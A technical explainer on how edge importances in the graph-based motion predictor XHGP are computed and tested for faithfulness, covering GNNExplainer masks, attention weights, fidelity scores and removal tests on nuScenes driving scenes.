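$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{dist}(y, \hat{y}) + \alpha_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \alpha_2 H(M) + \beta_1 \lVert F \rVert_1 + \beta_2 H(F)$$

Here ŷ is the trajectory the model originally predicted, and y is the trajectory it predicts with the masks applied. The formula doesn't use the recorded future trajectory, so the method can explain a bad forecast as readily as a good one.

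The second term is the size penalty, which adds up all the values in the edge mask M. Its coefficient α₁ sets how many metres closer to the original trajectory the prediction must come to justify keeping one more edge at full strength. If α₁ is 0.05, the prediction must come at least 5 cm closer. The third term penalises entropy, which pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, a mask value of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, a value of 0.9 has 0.33, and a value of 0 or 1 has none. The last two terms apply the same size and entropy penalties to F, a mask over node features such as speed and turning rate.

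Scoring the mask by distance instead of class changes which edges it keeps. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a simple one-layer classifier, the ideal GNNExplainer mask keeps exactly the edges that push towards the predicted class, dropping both opposing and irrelevant edges. A trajectory mask should treat opposing edges differently, because removing any of them changes the forecast.

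However, a learned mask can also miss influential edges when their effects cancel. Suppose that a pedestrian holds the forecast back by 1 m, a car close behind pushes it forward by 1 m, and the two effects add. Dropping either edge alone moves the trajectory by 1 m, but dropping both leaves it unchanged and avoids the size penalty for two edges, so the mask with the lowest loss omits both.

### When either of two edges would do

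Suppose that two pedestrians walk side by side over the crossing, and that either one is enough for the model to predict a stop. Let a and b be the mask values on their edges to the turning car. The masked forecast differs from the original by 3(1−a)(1−b) metres, which is 0 if either edge is at full strength and 3 m if both are off. With α₁ = 1 and the other penalties left out, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = 3(1-a)(1-b) + a + b$$

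The loss is 2 with both edges, 1 with one edge and 3 with neither. The best mask therefore keeps one pedestrian, and the loss is the same whichever one it keeps. The table shows the search from a start where a happens to be slightly higher. Each update changes each mask value by 0.2 times the slope of the loss and keeps it between 0 and 1.

| Update | First pedestrian (a) | Second pedestrian (b) |
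|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both values rise in the first update. The first edge then accounts for so much of the trajectory that raising b would bring the trajectory closer at a rate of only 0.96 m per unit, which is less than the penalty of 1, so b falls from then on. Swapping the two starting values makes the search keep the second pedestrian's edge instead. Without the size penalty, the search from the same start ends at 1 and 0.79, and both pedestrians look important.

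He and colleagues' analysis of the penalties is consistent with this. The size term pushes every edge's value down with the same force, whatever the edge does. The entropy term has no effect on average at the start, when the values are around 0.5, but it then pushes each value further in the direction it first moved. Random initial differences can therefore become clear 0s or 1s. The analysis considers one edge at a time, so it doesn't cover competition between redundant edges.

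The size penalty can also determine which edges the mask keeps, independent of the starting values. Suppose information about a pedestrian reaches the turning car both directly, through one edge, and via a parked car, through two. If either route alone preserves the forecast, the mask with the lowest penalty keeps the direct route because it has fewer edges, even if the model relies equally on both. A low mask value can therefore mean either that an edge has no influence or only that another edge can replace it.

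### One mask for each mode

XHGP's encoder computes one set of attention weights for all ten modes, but a learned mask explains only one mode, because the distance in its loss refers to one trajectory. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues usually explain the most probable mode, and they fit a new mask at every time step of a scene.

A car at a T-junction illustrates how edge importance differs between modes. In the most probable mode, which matches the recording, the car turns right. In a less probable one, it goes straight. For the right turn, the most important interaction was with the pedestrians crossing the road, and the recorded car did enter the junction slowly before turning. For the straight trajectory, the surrounding cars became more important, while pedestrians on the sidewalk, who only marked the edge of the road, mattered less.

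This result is plausible, and attention weights could not have produced it. But it covers only one scene, and masks did not clearly outperform attention weights in the study's removal tests. The picture also shows only edges between road users, although the study found that lane nodes were the most influential part of the graph.

The loss includes the distance between trajectories but not their probabilities. Suppose that without the crossing pedestrians the model would predict the same right turn but give it a probability of 20% instead of 60%. If the program compares the two right turns, the distance is zero and the pedestrians look irrelevant. If it compares the most probable mode before and after masking, it may compare a right turn with a straight trajectory and find a large distance. The first comparison explains the trajectory's shape, and the second partly explains why the model gives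 it the highest probability. XHGP also samples its routes at random, so the program has to hold the random choices fixed, or some of the measured distance will come from chance.

### What the mask covers

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues apply the mask in the scene encoder, where the nodes exchange messages. The route policy and the decoder that produces the trajectory then run as usual. These later stages influence the mask values, because the program measures the distance at the end, but the mask doesn't show how they work. For example, a value of 0 on the edge between two lane segments means that the encoder can do without that message, but the route policy may still need the link to get from one segment to the next.

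The focal agent's past motion also reaches the later stages by a path that bypasses the graph, so an edge mask cannot block it. Setting all the mask values to 0 shows how much the edges together contribute to the forecast. If the predicted trajectory then moves by only 30 cm, the edges contribute little, even if the mask ranks them clearly.

The result also depends on where in the encoder the mask is applied. In the earlier example with two parked cars and a pedestrian, the weighted sum was −0.31. A mask that multiplies messages after the softmax removes only the first parked car's contribution, which changes the sum to −0.37. Deleting the car before the softmax also redistributes its weight to the other neighbours, which changes the sum to −0.925. A mask applied after the softmax can therefore assign low importance to a car even though deleting that car from the scene would change the forecast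 considerably.

### Other ways to score the edges

GNNExplainer starts a new search for every prediction. PGExplainer trains a second network on many examples to predict which edges matter, as Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. This would suit driving, where one scene may need masks for ten modes at every time step, but the second network can make its own errors. GraphMask learns gates that switch off messages separately in each layer. In XHGP, it could show that the edge from the pedestrian to the parked car matters in the first round but not the second, whereas a GNNExplainer mask gives that edge one value for both rounds.

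Gradients need no search because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every edge. But in the example of the two pedestrians, when both edges are at full strength, slightly weakening one doesn't change the forecast, so both gradients are zero and neither pedestrian seems to matter. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem. With both edges rising together from 0 to 1, it assigns 1.5 m to each pedestrian, which adds up to the full 3 m. Like Shapley values, it divides a total among the inputs. In most networks, the result is an approximation that depends on the number of steps. Feng and colleagues make it exact with eight evaluations in their four-block network, but only by restricting the network to polynomial operations, which excludes the softmax in XHGP's attention.

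Other methods score whole walks, such as from the pedestrian to the parked car and on to the turning car. The GATT calculation also follows such paths, but it multiplies only attention weights, while walk relevance accounts for the content of the messages. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers, but an algorithm by He and colleagues finds the most relevant walk without listing them all. On an artificial infection network with four layers, it recovered 99% of the true infection paths, compared with 91% for an earlier approximation. XHGP has only two rounds of message passing, so a program could probably list every walk.

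### Do repeated runs give the same mask?

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explanation methods on five datasets, including a citation network and film ratings. They ran each method repeatedly on the same input and measured how similar the resulting edge values were, where 1 means identical. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.99 on average, depending on the task, and GraphMask 0.80 to 0.89. The gradient methods scored 1.00 because they have no random start.

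The score behind GNNExplainer's reassuring figures compares the mask values and not their order. Two unrelated masks with random values between 0.45 and 0.55 would also score about 0.96, because all their values are nearly equal. Older tests compared the highest-ranked edges and found more disagreement. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ran GNNExplainer five times on an artificial dataset and counted the mismatches among the top six edges. GNNExplainer averaged 4.39 mismatches and PGExplainer averaged 1.38. If each replaced edge counts as two mismatches, about two of GNNExplainer's six edges changed between runs.

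A stable mask can still be uninformative. Nerini and colleagues removed edges in the order each method ranked them, and scored the method by how often this lowered the model's output more than removing edges in random order. A method no better than chance scores about 0.5, or less if there are many ties. GNNExplainer scored 0.48 to 0.60, while Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each gradient by its input scored 0.83 to 1.00. The simpler method averaged at most 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 seconds for GNNExplainer.

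Ying and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. On their hardest artificial dataset, GNNExplainer scored 0.875, gradients 0.667 and averaged attention weights 0.612. But they measured agreement with a pattern they had planted in the graph, while Nerini and colleagues measured the effect on the model, which is closer to faithfulness. A likely reason for GNNExplainer's weak result in Nerini and colleagues' test comes from He and colleagues. They found that on real datasets, its masks often resembled a rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest, so the masks carried little information about which selected edges mattered most. That reason may not apply to XHGP's distance-based version, and none of these tests used a motion predictor.

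The learned mask also depends on the penalty settings. *GRExplainer* (2025) explains two networks for graphs that change over time. A size penalty of about 0.005 worked best for one network on all three datasets, while the best value for the other ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which deals with graphs of facts, uses GNNExplainer with a size penalty of 1 on three datasets and 4 on a fourth. A setting that works on one driving dataset may therefore need adjusting for another, and changing it can add or remove edges in the explanation even when the predictor stays the same.

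Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, describe how an attacker can alter a few edges so that the prediction stays correct but the explanation from GNNExplainer or PGExplainer changes drastically. Their defence explains many altered versions of the graph and combines the results by voting. On one artificial dataset, it guarantees that at least two of the five correct edges remain in the explanation when an attacker changes about six edges on average. Attacks are a worst case, but edges in a traffic graph also change without an attacker. In XHGP, a parked car gains or loses its edge to the focal agent as the distance between them crosses 20 m.

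Nerini and colleagues recommend running methods with a random start several times before relying on the result. This matters particularly for XHGP's pictures, in which edge thickness changes from one time step to the next. With a single run per time step, a reader can't tell whether an edge became thinner because the scene changed or because the search started from a different point. Repeated runs would also reveal redundant edges. With random starts, the edge for each of the two pedestrians on the crossing would remain in about half of the runs, and a developer who saw only one run would conclude that one of the pedestrians didn't matter.

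## Do edge importances pass tests of faithfulness on driving scenes?

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues tested both kinds of edge importance, XHGP's attention weights and GNNExplainer's masks, on nuScenes scenes. They used each to select the important edges for the most probable trajectory, then removed some of the edges and reran the model. With only the important edges left, almost every forecast changed, so neither method found edges that were enough to preserve the forecast. It is less clear what this means for the explanations, because the test removes very different numbers of edges and leaves the model with graphs unlike those it was trained on.

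### Two removals and a 2 m rule

Both methods give each edge a score between 0 and 1, and an edge counts as important if it scores 0.8 or more. In scene i, let $|M_i|$ be the number of edges and $|m_i|$ the number of important ones. The model originally predicts the trajectory $\hat{y}_i$. It predicts $y_i^{\text{drop}}$ without the important edges and $y_i^{\text{keep}}$ with only the important edges. Over N scenes, the three scores are

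$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\Big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[d(y_i^{\text{drop}},\hat{y}_i)\ge 2\text{ m}\big], \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[d(y_i^{\text{keep}},\hat{y}_i)\ge 2\text{ m}\big]$$

where d is the distance between two trajectories, and the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. An ideal explanation would have a Fidelity+ of 1, because the forecast always changes without the important edges, and a Fidelity− of 0, because those edges alone always preserve it.

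Carrasco Limeros and colleagues call d a Euclidean distance but don't specify how they combine the twelve positions of a trajectory, and the choice can change the result. If a removal lowers the predicted speed by 0.5 m/s throughout, the positions move by 1.6 m on average and by 3 m at the end. The forecast then counts as unchanged if d is the average distance, but as changed if d is the maximum.

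In their 2022 preprint, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues counted a forecast as unchanged only if it exactly matched the original, but reported the same scores as in the later version. A network with continuous outputs will rarely predict exactly the same trajectory after losing edges. The scores fit the later version's 2 m rule much better, so they probably used that rule for both versions.

### What the scores mean

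| Score | Attention | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (higher means fewer edges selected) | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Fidelity+ (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Fidelity− (lower is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Removing the important edges changed 47% of the forecasts for GNNExplainer and 57% for attention, so the selected edges were necessary in about half the cases. Keeping only those edges changed 97% and 96% of the forecasts, respectively, so they were sufficient in only 3% and 4% of cases. These are poor results by the study's own definition, in which a lower Fidelity− is better.

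This is surprising for GNNExplainer, which searches for a mask that keeps the trajectory close to the original. The threshold may be responsible. If the search gives ten edges a value of 0.7 each, the masked model may reproduce the trajectory well, but the test then deletes all ten if the threshold is higher than 0.7. One could check whether the search succeeded by measuring how far the trajectory predicted with the unthresholded mask is from the original.

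The two methods also select different amounts. A sparsity of 0.81 means that GNNExplainer selects about 19% of the graph, while attention selects about 36%. The four results look different when we arrange them by how much the test removed:

| What the test removed | Share of the graph | Forecasts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer's important edges | 19% | 47% |
| Attention's important edges | 36% | 57% |
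| All edges except attention's important ones | 64% | 96% |
| All edges except GNNExplainer's important ones | 81% | 97% |

The more edges the test removed, the more forecasts changed, whether or not the methods had rated those edges important. The same pattern could arise if the selections were meaningless, though it doesn't prove that they are.

To estimate how well chance might do, suppose that every forecast depends on exactly three edges and that losing any of them moves it by at least 2 m. If we select 19% of the edges at random, removing them has a 47% chance (1 − 0.81³) of changing the forecast, and keeping only them has a 99% chance (1 − 0.19³). These figures are almost the same as GNNExplainer's. A random 36% would give 74% and 95%, so attention would do worse than chance on necessity. Real forecasts don't all depend on three edges, so this calculation can't establish that either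 method is no better than chance. But Carrasco Limeros and colleagues don't report results for a random selection of equal size, and without them we can't tell from these scores whether the methods beat chance or which one is better.

A further control would be to rerun the model on the complete graph, because XHGP samples routes at random, which alone could move some forecasts by 2 m.

### What counts as a high attention weight

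A threshold of 0.8 makes sense for a learned mask, whose values can all be close to 1. Attention weights sum to a fixed total, so whether they reach 0.8 depends on how one scales them. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues mention normalisation and thresholding only in general terms, without saying how they scaled the attention weights.

This matters a lot in the earlier example of the turning car, whose two parked neighbours had full shares of 0.21 and 0.09, while the pedestrian had 0.20.

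| Scaling | First parked car | Second parked car | Pedestrian | Important at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shares, unscaled | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.20 | None |
| Object-level weights only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Pedestrian |
| Full shares divided by the largest | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.95 | First parked car and pedestrian |

The published result is unlikely to be based on unscaled full shares. The shares at each receiving node add up to 1, so at most one incoming edge per node can reach 0.8. For 36% of all edges to reach 0.8, nodes would need fewer than three incoming edges on average, and nearly all nodes would need one dominant neighbour. In XHGP, however, every lane segment receives an edge from the focal agent, and usually others from the preceding segment, adjacent lanes and nearby vehicles.

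Object-level weights could reach 36% more easily because a lane segment with only one predecessor must give that edge a weight of 1, regardless of traffic. Many of the important edges would then reflect the shape of the road network. If the weights were instead divided by the largest one, the selection would depend on whether the largest was taken per node, per edge type or per scene. The published scores for attention therefore depend on an unstated scaling rule as well as the weights.

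### Does it matter that the two methods agree?

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues present the scores as a quantitative validation. They consider the two methods' results similar, both in the scores and in the pictures. One picture shows a city-centre scene with many pedestrians, parked cars and moving cars, where the focal agent approaches an intersection to turn right and stops at the pedestrian crossing. Both methods highlighted similar interactions in this scene, though GNNExplainer seemed more sensitive to all the interactions with the focal agent.

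Similar fidelity scores don't show that two quite different methods chose the same edges, so their agreement may support them less than it seems to. Two selections with no edge in common could each change half of the forecasts. A direct measure of overlap would divide the number of edges that both methods select by the number that at least one selects. For selections of 19% and 36% of the same graph's edges, this overlap would be about 0.14 by chance and at most 0.53.

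Attention weights and GNNExplainer also agree partly by construction. An edge with an attention weight near zero carries almost no message, so GNNExplainer can drop it without changing the predicted trajectory. Both methods will then rate the edge unimportant, probably rightly as far as the direct message is concerned, but this doesn't show whether they rank the remaining edges correctly. Neither method scores the route by which the focal agent's own past bypasses the graph.

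People are also more likely to accept an explanation that matches what they expect of a driver. *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) shows the attention weights for a car waiting while pedestrians cross from right to left. In the most confident forecast, the car waits a little longer and then accelerates slowly, which is close to what it did. The largest weight is on the slower pedestrian on the right, who is directly in the car's path and will be the last to clear it. The paper says this suggests that the prediction takes the pedestrian into account. That explanation is plausible, but a test of faithfulness would delete the pedestrian and check whether the model then predicts that the car sets off earlier.

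Across the nuScenes validation data, lanes were XHGP's most influential nodes, and the most influential edges for the most probable trajectory were those from pedestrians to vehicles and between vehicles. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues find this consistent with human driving, in which the road layout determines which manoeuvres are possible and other road users affect how the driver carries them out. Hiding lanes from XHGP reduced its accuracy far more than hiding road users did, which independently supports the ranking of lanes. The ranking of edge types is harder to assess. If it comes from averaged attention weights, it favours rare types, because a lone pedestrian automatically gets an object-level weight of 1.

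Vehicles and pedestrians that only mark the edge of the road, such as people on the sidewalk, get higher scores than people would expect. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suspect that XHGP uses them to locate the kerb. If so, these edge importances are faithful despite looking wrong, and they reveal a fault that a developer could correct by adding kerbs to the map.

Their suggestion can be tested. If it is right, deleting people on the sidewalk should shift the forecast sideways more than it changes the speed. Moving them a few metres along the kerb should make little difference, because they would still mark the same edge of the road. If XHGP were retrained with kerbs in the map, these people's importance scores should fall. The published fidelity scores cannot test the suggestion, because they combine all the graph edges.

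### Graphs the model has never seen

A removal test assumes that the model still behaves normally after the removal. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption often fails. In one of their examples, a network recognises molecules likely to cause mutations, and the correct explanation is a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, which has only two edges. No molecule in the training data consists of that group alone, so the network's answer for the isolated group may be wrong even though the explanation is right.

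*GInX-Eval* (2023) illustrates the problem with the same kind of molecule. In the network's internal representations, the explanations of a toxic molecule were closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones. The faithfulness ranking of explanation methods also differed between datasets, and the paper argues that distribution shift makes it impossible to tell whether the differences come from the data itself.

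For XHGP, the shift is probably worst in Fidelity−. Keeping only GNNExplainer's important edges removes about four fifths of the graph, so the 97% may partly reflect erratic behaviour on fragments of a scene. The shift should also depend on which type of edge is removed. Without any edges from pedestrians, the messages resemble those on a street with no pedestrians nearby, which is common in the training data. But removing the edges between successive lane segments leaves the encoder with a road whose pieces exchange no information, unlike any real map. Separate scores for each edge type would therefore be easier to interpret.

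Zheng and colleagues measured how misleading fidelity scores can be. They took four datasets in which the correct explanation is known and gradually corrupted it, removing up to 90% of the right edges and adding up to 90% of the wrong ones. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, to check whether the scores got worse as the explanations did. A perfect Fidelity+ would have a correlation of −1 with the number of errors in the explanation. For a standard graph convolutional network, the four correlations were 0.23, 0.10, −0.92 and −0.19. On the two datasets with positive correlations, worse explanations tended to get slightly better scores.

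### Comparing selections of equal size

The simplest repair is to control for how much each method selects. According to *FlowX* (2022), explanations with higher sparsity tend to have lower Fidelity+ and higher Fidelity−, so a fair comparison needs similar sparsity. XHGP's results fit this pattern, with GNNExplainer having the higher sparsity, the lower Fidelity+ and the slightly higher Fidelity−. A better test would rank the edges by each method's scores and remove the same number from the top of each ranking. This would also avoid most of the problem of scaling attention weights, since dividing all the weights in a scene by the same number doesn't change their order.

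*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) compares methods at several fixed levels of sparsity, starting at 0.5, and measures how much each method's fidelity varies between levels. This guards against choosing only the level at which a favoured method does best.

Equal sparsity can still affect predictions differently from scene to scene. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that removing half the edges may not affect a node with many neighbours but may change the prediction for a node with few. A car on a busy street might keep ten of its twenty neighbours, including several that give the model much the same information, while a car on a quiet road might keep one of two. Comparing methods at equal sparsity also doesn't address distribution shift, because both methods would still leave the model with a fragment of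 the scene.

### Removing a few edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues reduce the shift by removing only a random part of the edges in question. Let G be the whole graph, R the explanation, and p the probability that the model gives to the correct class. $E_\alpha$ keeps each edge of a set with probability α. Their revised scores are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R))\big], \qquad \text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(R \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus R))\big]$$

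Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the original scores, which remove all the edges being tested at once. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 removes nothing, which avoids any shift but provides no information. Zheng and colleagues chose α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and averaged over 50 random draws. If GNNExplainer selects 19 edges in a graph of 100, the necessity test would remove about two of them in each draw, and the sufficiency test would remove about eight of the other 81.

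The revised Fidelity+ had correlations of −0.99 to −1 with the number of errors for the same graph convolutional network. Results for another network, GIN, were equally good on three datasets. On the fourth, every fidelity score, including the revised ones, ranked worse explanations above better ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that dataset. The revised scores therefore still require a model that makes reasonable predictions when a few edges are missing.

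Small removals can understate the importance of edges when one can stand in for another. In the earlier example of two pedestrians on a crossing, the forecast moves by 3 m only if both disappear. With α₁ = 0.1, both disappear in one draw out of a hundred, so the average movement is just 3 cm and the pair looks unimportant. Removing the whole selection would have revealed its effect. A 2 m rule would make the problem worse, because removing two or three edges will seldom move a forecast that far. A version for trajectories should probably record how far the forecast moves and try several values of α.

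The revised scores don't correct for the size of the selection either. They would remove between three and four edges at a time from attention's selection of 36, but two from GNNExplainer's. Zheng and colleagues note that an explanation containing the entire graph gets the best possible score, and that their revision doesn't solve this. The test therefore needs selections of equal size as well as small random removals.

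### Sampling many versions of a scene

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, use a more general definition of the two tests. To measure sufficiency, one leaves the explanation R alone and makes many random changes to the rest of the graph. To measure necessity, one changes the explanation and leaves the rest alone. With Δ equal to 1 if a change alters the predicted class and 0 otherwise, the scores are

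$$\text{Suf}(R) = e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}, \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = 1 - e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}$$

Suf averages over changes outside R, and Nec averages over changes inside it. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of Suf and Nec, which is zero if either is zero.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction can have zero faithfulness. Their example is a classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph contains at least one edge. For a triangle, any single edge is a smallest explanation, because one edge is enough for a "yes". But changing or removing that edge leaves the other two in place, so the output is still "yes" and the edge has zero necessity.

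A set of edges is a core if it guarantees the prediction no matter which other edges are added back, and no smaller part of it does the same. They also show that an explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a core, and that its necessity is above zero exactly when it shares at least one edge with every core.

The results are about classification, but a 2 m rule similarly classifies the forecast for each altered scene as close to the original or not. If either pedestrian on the crossing is enough to preserve the predicted stop, each one's edge is a core. GNNExplainer's size penalty leads it to keep only one of them. That edge has perfect sufficiency and zero necessity, while an explanation with both edges would do well on both tests. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set can therefore fail the necessity test even when its search succeeds. This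 may have lowered GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ on XHGP, but it cannot explain the very poor Fidelity−.

Sampling can also expose explanations that pass the simpler test by luck. In the earlier example of a pedestrian and a following car whose effects cancel, an explanation that omits both edges passes the test behind Fidelity−. But the forecast moves in a sampled version of the scene that contains only one of the two. If it moves by 2 m or more, the sample counts against the explanation.

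*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) includes sampled tests of sufficiency and necessity in a broader set of measures. These tests follow Zheng and colleagues in using random edits to limit distribution shift. The paper lists 16 earlier studies that evaluate sufficiency, and only two of them account for this shift. XHGP's test, like most of those studies, does not.

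Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of their measures because it favours short explanations even if they omit important features. This is reasonable for judging quality, but comparisons between two methods still have to control for explanation size. They also choose the threshold for each experiment, picking the value that gives the best match with the known explanation or, where none is known, the highest combined sufficiency and necessity. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off such as 0.8, but it shows each method at its best, so a random selection would need its threshold chosen in the same way.

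Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that an explanation can have high fidelity even if the model relies on a coincidence in its training data. They score an explanation method by training a new network to focus on the parts of the graph that the method selects, then measuring how much better it does than an ordinary network on data unlike its training data. This score measures whether the explanations identify real causes, not whether they identify what the original model used. If XHGP does use people on the sidewalk to find the kerb, an explanation that shows this is faithful, but it could score badly because the new network would learn to rely on the same unreliable cue.

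### Which repairs have reached trajectories?

XHGP's published test uses none of these fixes. The studies that propose partial removals, sampled tests and retraining evaluate them on classification. Two studies of moving agents come closer to what is needed.

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested GNNExplainer, GraphMask and attention on simulated teams of three to five robots. The robots had to reach their goals without seeing each other, pass through a narrow gap, or search for a landmark, so they depended on messages from their teammates. Kailas and colleagues measured the size of the change in a robot's action, without a cut-off like the 2 m rule, and subtracted Fidelity− from Fidelity+. In ordinarily trained teams, GNNExplainer tended to score highest, followed by attention and then GraphMask.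 On a separate measure comparing the full output with the output from the explanation alone, attention was marginally better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and worse in the other four.

These comparisons also don't control for how much each method selects. Kailas and colleagues use the attention weights as edge strengths in the explanation, and 1 minus each weight in the remainder. In a team of five, the weights average 0.2, so the explanation keeps a fifth of the total edge strength and the remainder keeps four fifths. GNNExplainer's masks have no such fixed total. The robots' graphs are also small and contain no lanes, so the ranking may not apply to XHGP.

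*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) uses an insertion test on driving data. The test starts with none of the surrounding road users and adds them one at a time in order of importance. This gives a curve covering every number of road users from none to all, so two rankings could be compared with the same number included, without a threshold. Distribution shift should also be milder than in XHGP's test, because the map stays complete and a scene with fewer road users is still fairly ordinary.

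Jost and colleagues order the road users by Shapley values and measure the forecast's error against the recorded future. They don't test attention weights or edge masks. One could test the faithfulness of those by adding road users in the order given by the weights or the mask and measuring, after each addition, how close the forecast is to the model's forecast for the complete scene. Comparing the results with those for many random orders would provide the control that XHGP's scores lack.

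## What happens to the prediction when agents or lanes are removed?

Hiding every lane from XHGP more than doubles its error on nuScenes, while hiding every other road user raises it by about 9%. These averages measure how much the model relies on lanes and road users in general, whereas a thick edge in a picture is meant to show that one particular pedestrian mattered to one particular forecast. The obvious test is to take the pedestrian out of the scene and measure how far the forecast moves. However, researchers use "removal" for several operations, and each leaves something different behind.

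### Four kinds of removal

In the junction scene, one could remove the pedestrian in any of these ways:

| Operation | What the model loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the edge to the turning car | The direct message | Routes through the parked cars |
| Delete the pedestrian's node | Every message from the pedestrian | Other road users' reactions to the pedestrian |
| Hide some time steps | Part of the pedestrian's past motion | The node, its edges and the other time steps |
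| Substitute a pedestrian standing on the sidewalk | The movement over the crossing | A node that still marks the edge of the road |

Deleting a pedestrian's node doesn't remove all evidence of the pedestrian. If a turning car has already begun to brake for the pedestrian, its recorded speeds show the braking, and the model may predict a stop from that alone. A small change in the prediction after deletion then means only that the model didn't need the pedestrian's node, given the rest of the recording.

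Cutting a single edge can leave a road user with other ways to influence the prediction. In XHGP, a parked car sends messages to the turning car and to every lane segment within 10 m, and the route policy uses the lane nodes as input. If we cut only the edge between the two cars, the parked car can still influence the route through the lane nodes. A test of whether a road user matters therefore has to delete its whole node.

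In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out that removing an edge can mean either deleting it or suppressing it (setting its message to zero). In an attention network, deletion makes softmax rescale the remaining weights, whereas suppression leaves them unchanged, which is why the two gave different sums in the earlier three-neighbour example. They prove that the two always agree in a network that adds up its messages with fixed weights.

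They also measured how much the choice matters by building two edge rankings with Integrated Gradients, one for each operation, and scoring both rankings under both operations. In nine of eleven usable combinations of dataset and network, each ranking scored higher under the operation used to build it. None of the data came from traffic, but the same problem could easily affect XHGP. A common software version of GNNExplainer scales messages after the network has computed the weights, which corresponds to suppression. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues describe their fidelity test as feeding a new graph to the network, which suggests deletion. If their mask worked like the common version and their test did delete edges, the test used a different operation from the one used to build the mask.

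Removing one road user at a time also misses those that have the same effect, like the two pedestrians on the crossing, because one remains when the other is removed. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, therefore start with an empty road, add each car on its own and measure how far the planned path moves. In their example, either of two approaching cars is enough to stop a vehicle from turning left, so this test counts both as relevant.

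Adding cars to an empty road has the opposite weakness, because it misses road users that matter only in combination. An oncoming car may have no effect on its own but force the vehicle to wait if a parked van blocks half the road. Deleting the oncoming car from the full scene would reveal this, so it makes sense to run both tests.

*Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) combines deletion with three imagined changes in which a nearby vehicle stops hard, speeds up or changes lane. Deleting a car in the next lane may have no effect on the current plan, but the car could become dangerous if it moved over. This part of the score measures potential danger, because it is based on whether the altered path comes too close to the autonomous vehicle's. Testing what a predictor depends on would require giving it the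 altered motion as input and checking whether its forecast changes.

### XHGP without lanes or road users

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues simulated a perception system that misses a growing share of the scene, and measured XHGP's error without retraining it. The figures are minADE in metres with five modes:

| Share detected | Incomplete lanes | Incomplete histories of other road users |
|---|---|---|
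| 100% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| 0% | 2.72 | 1.38 |

Removing a tenth of the lane information worsens the predictions more than removing all the other road users. The miss rate rises from 53% to 80% without any lanes, and to 58% without the other road users. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues think the vehicle's own past and the road layout are enough to infer most trajectories, and that nuScenes has too few scenes in which interactions are crucial.

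The two columns show different operations, except in the bottom row. For road users, the researchers hid random time steps, so at 50% a pedestrian would typically remain in the graph with about half of the recorded positions. Two or three positions may be enough to show where the pedestrian is heading. The slow rise in the right-hand column therefore doesn't show that the model can cope with losing half of the road users.

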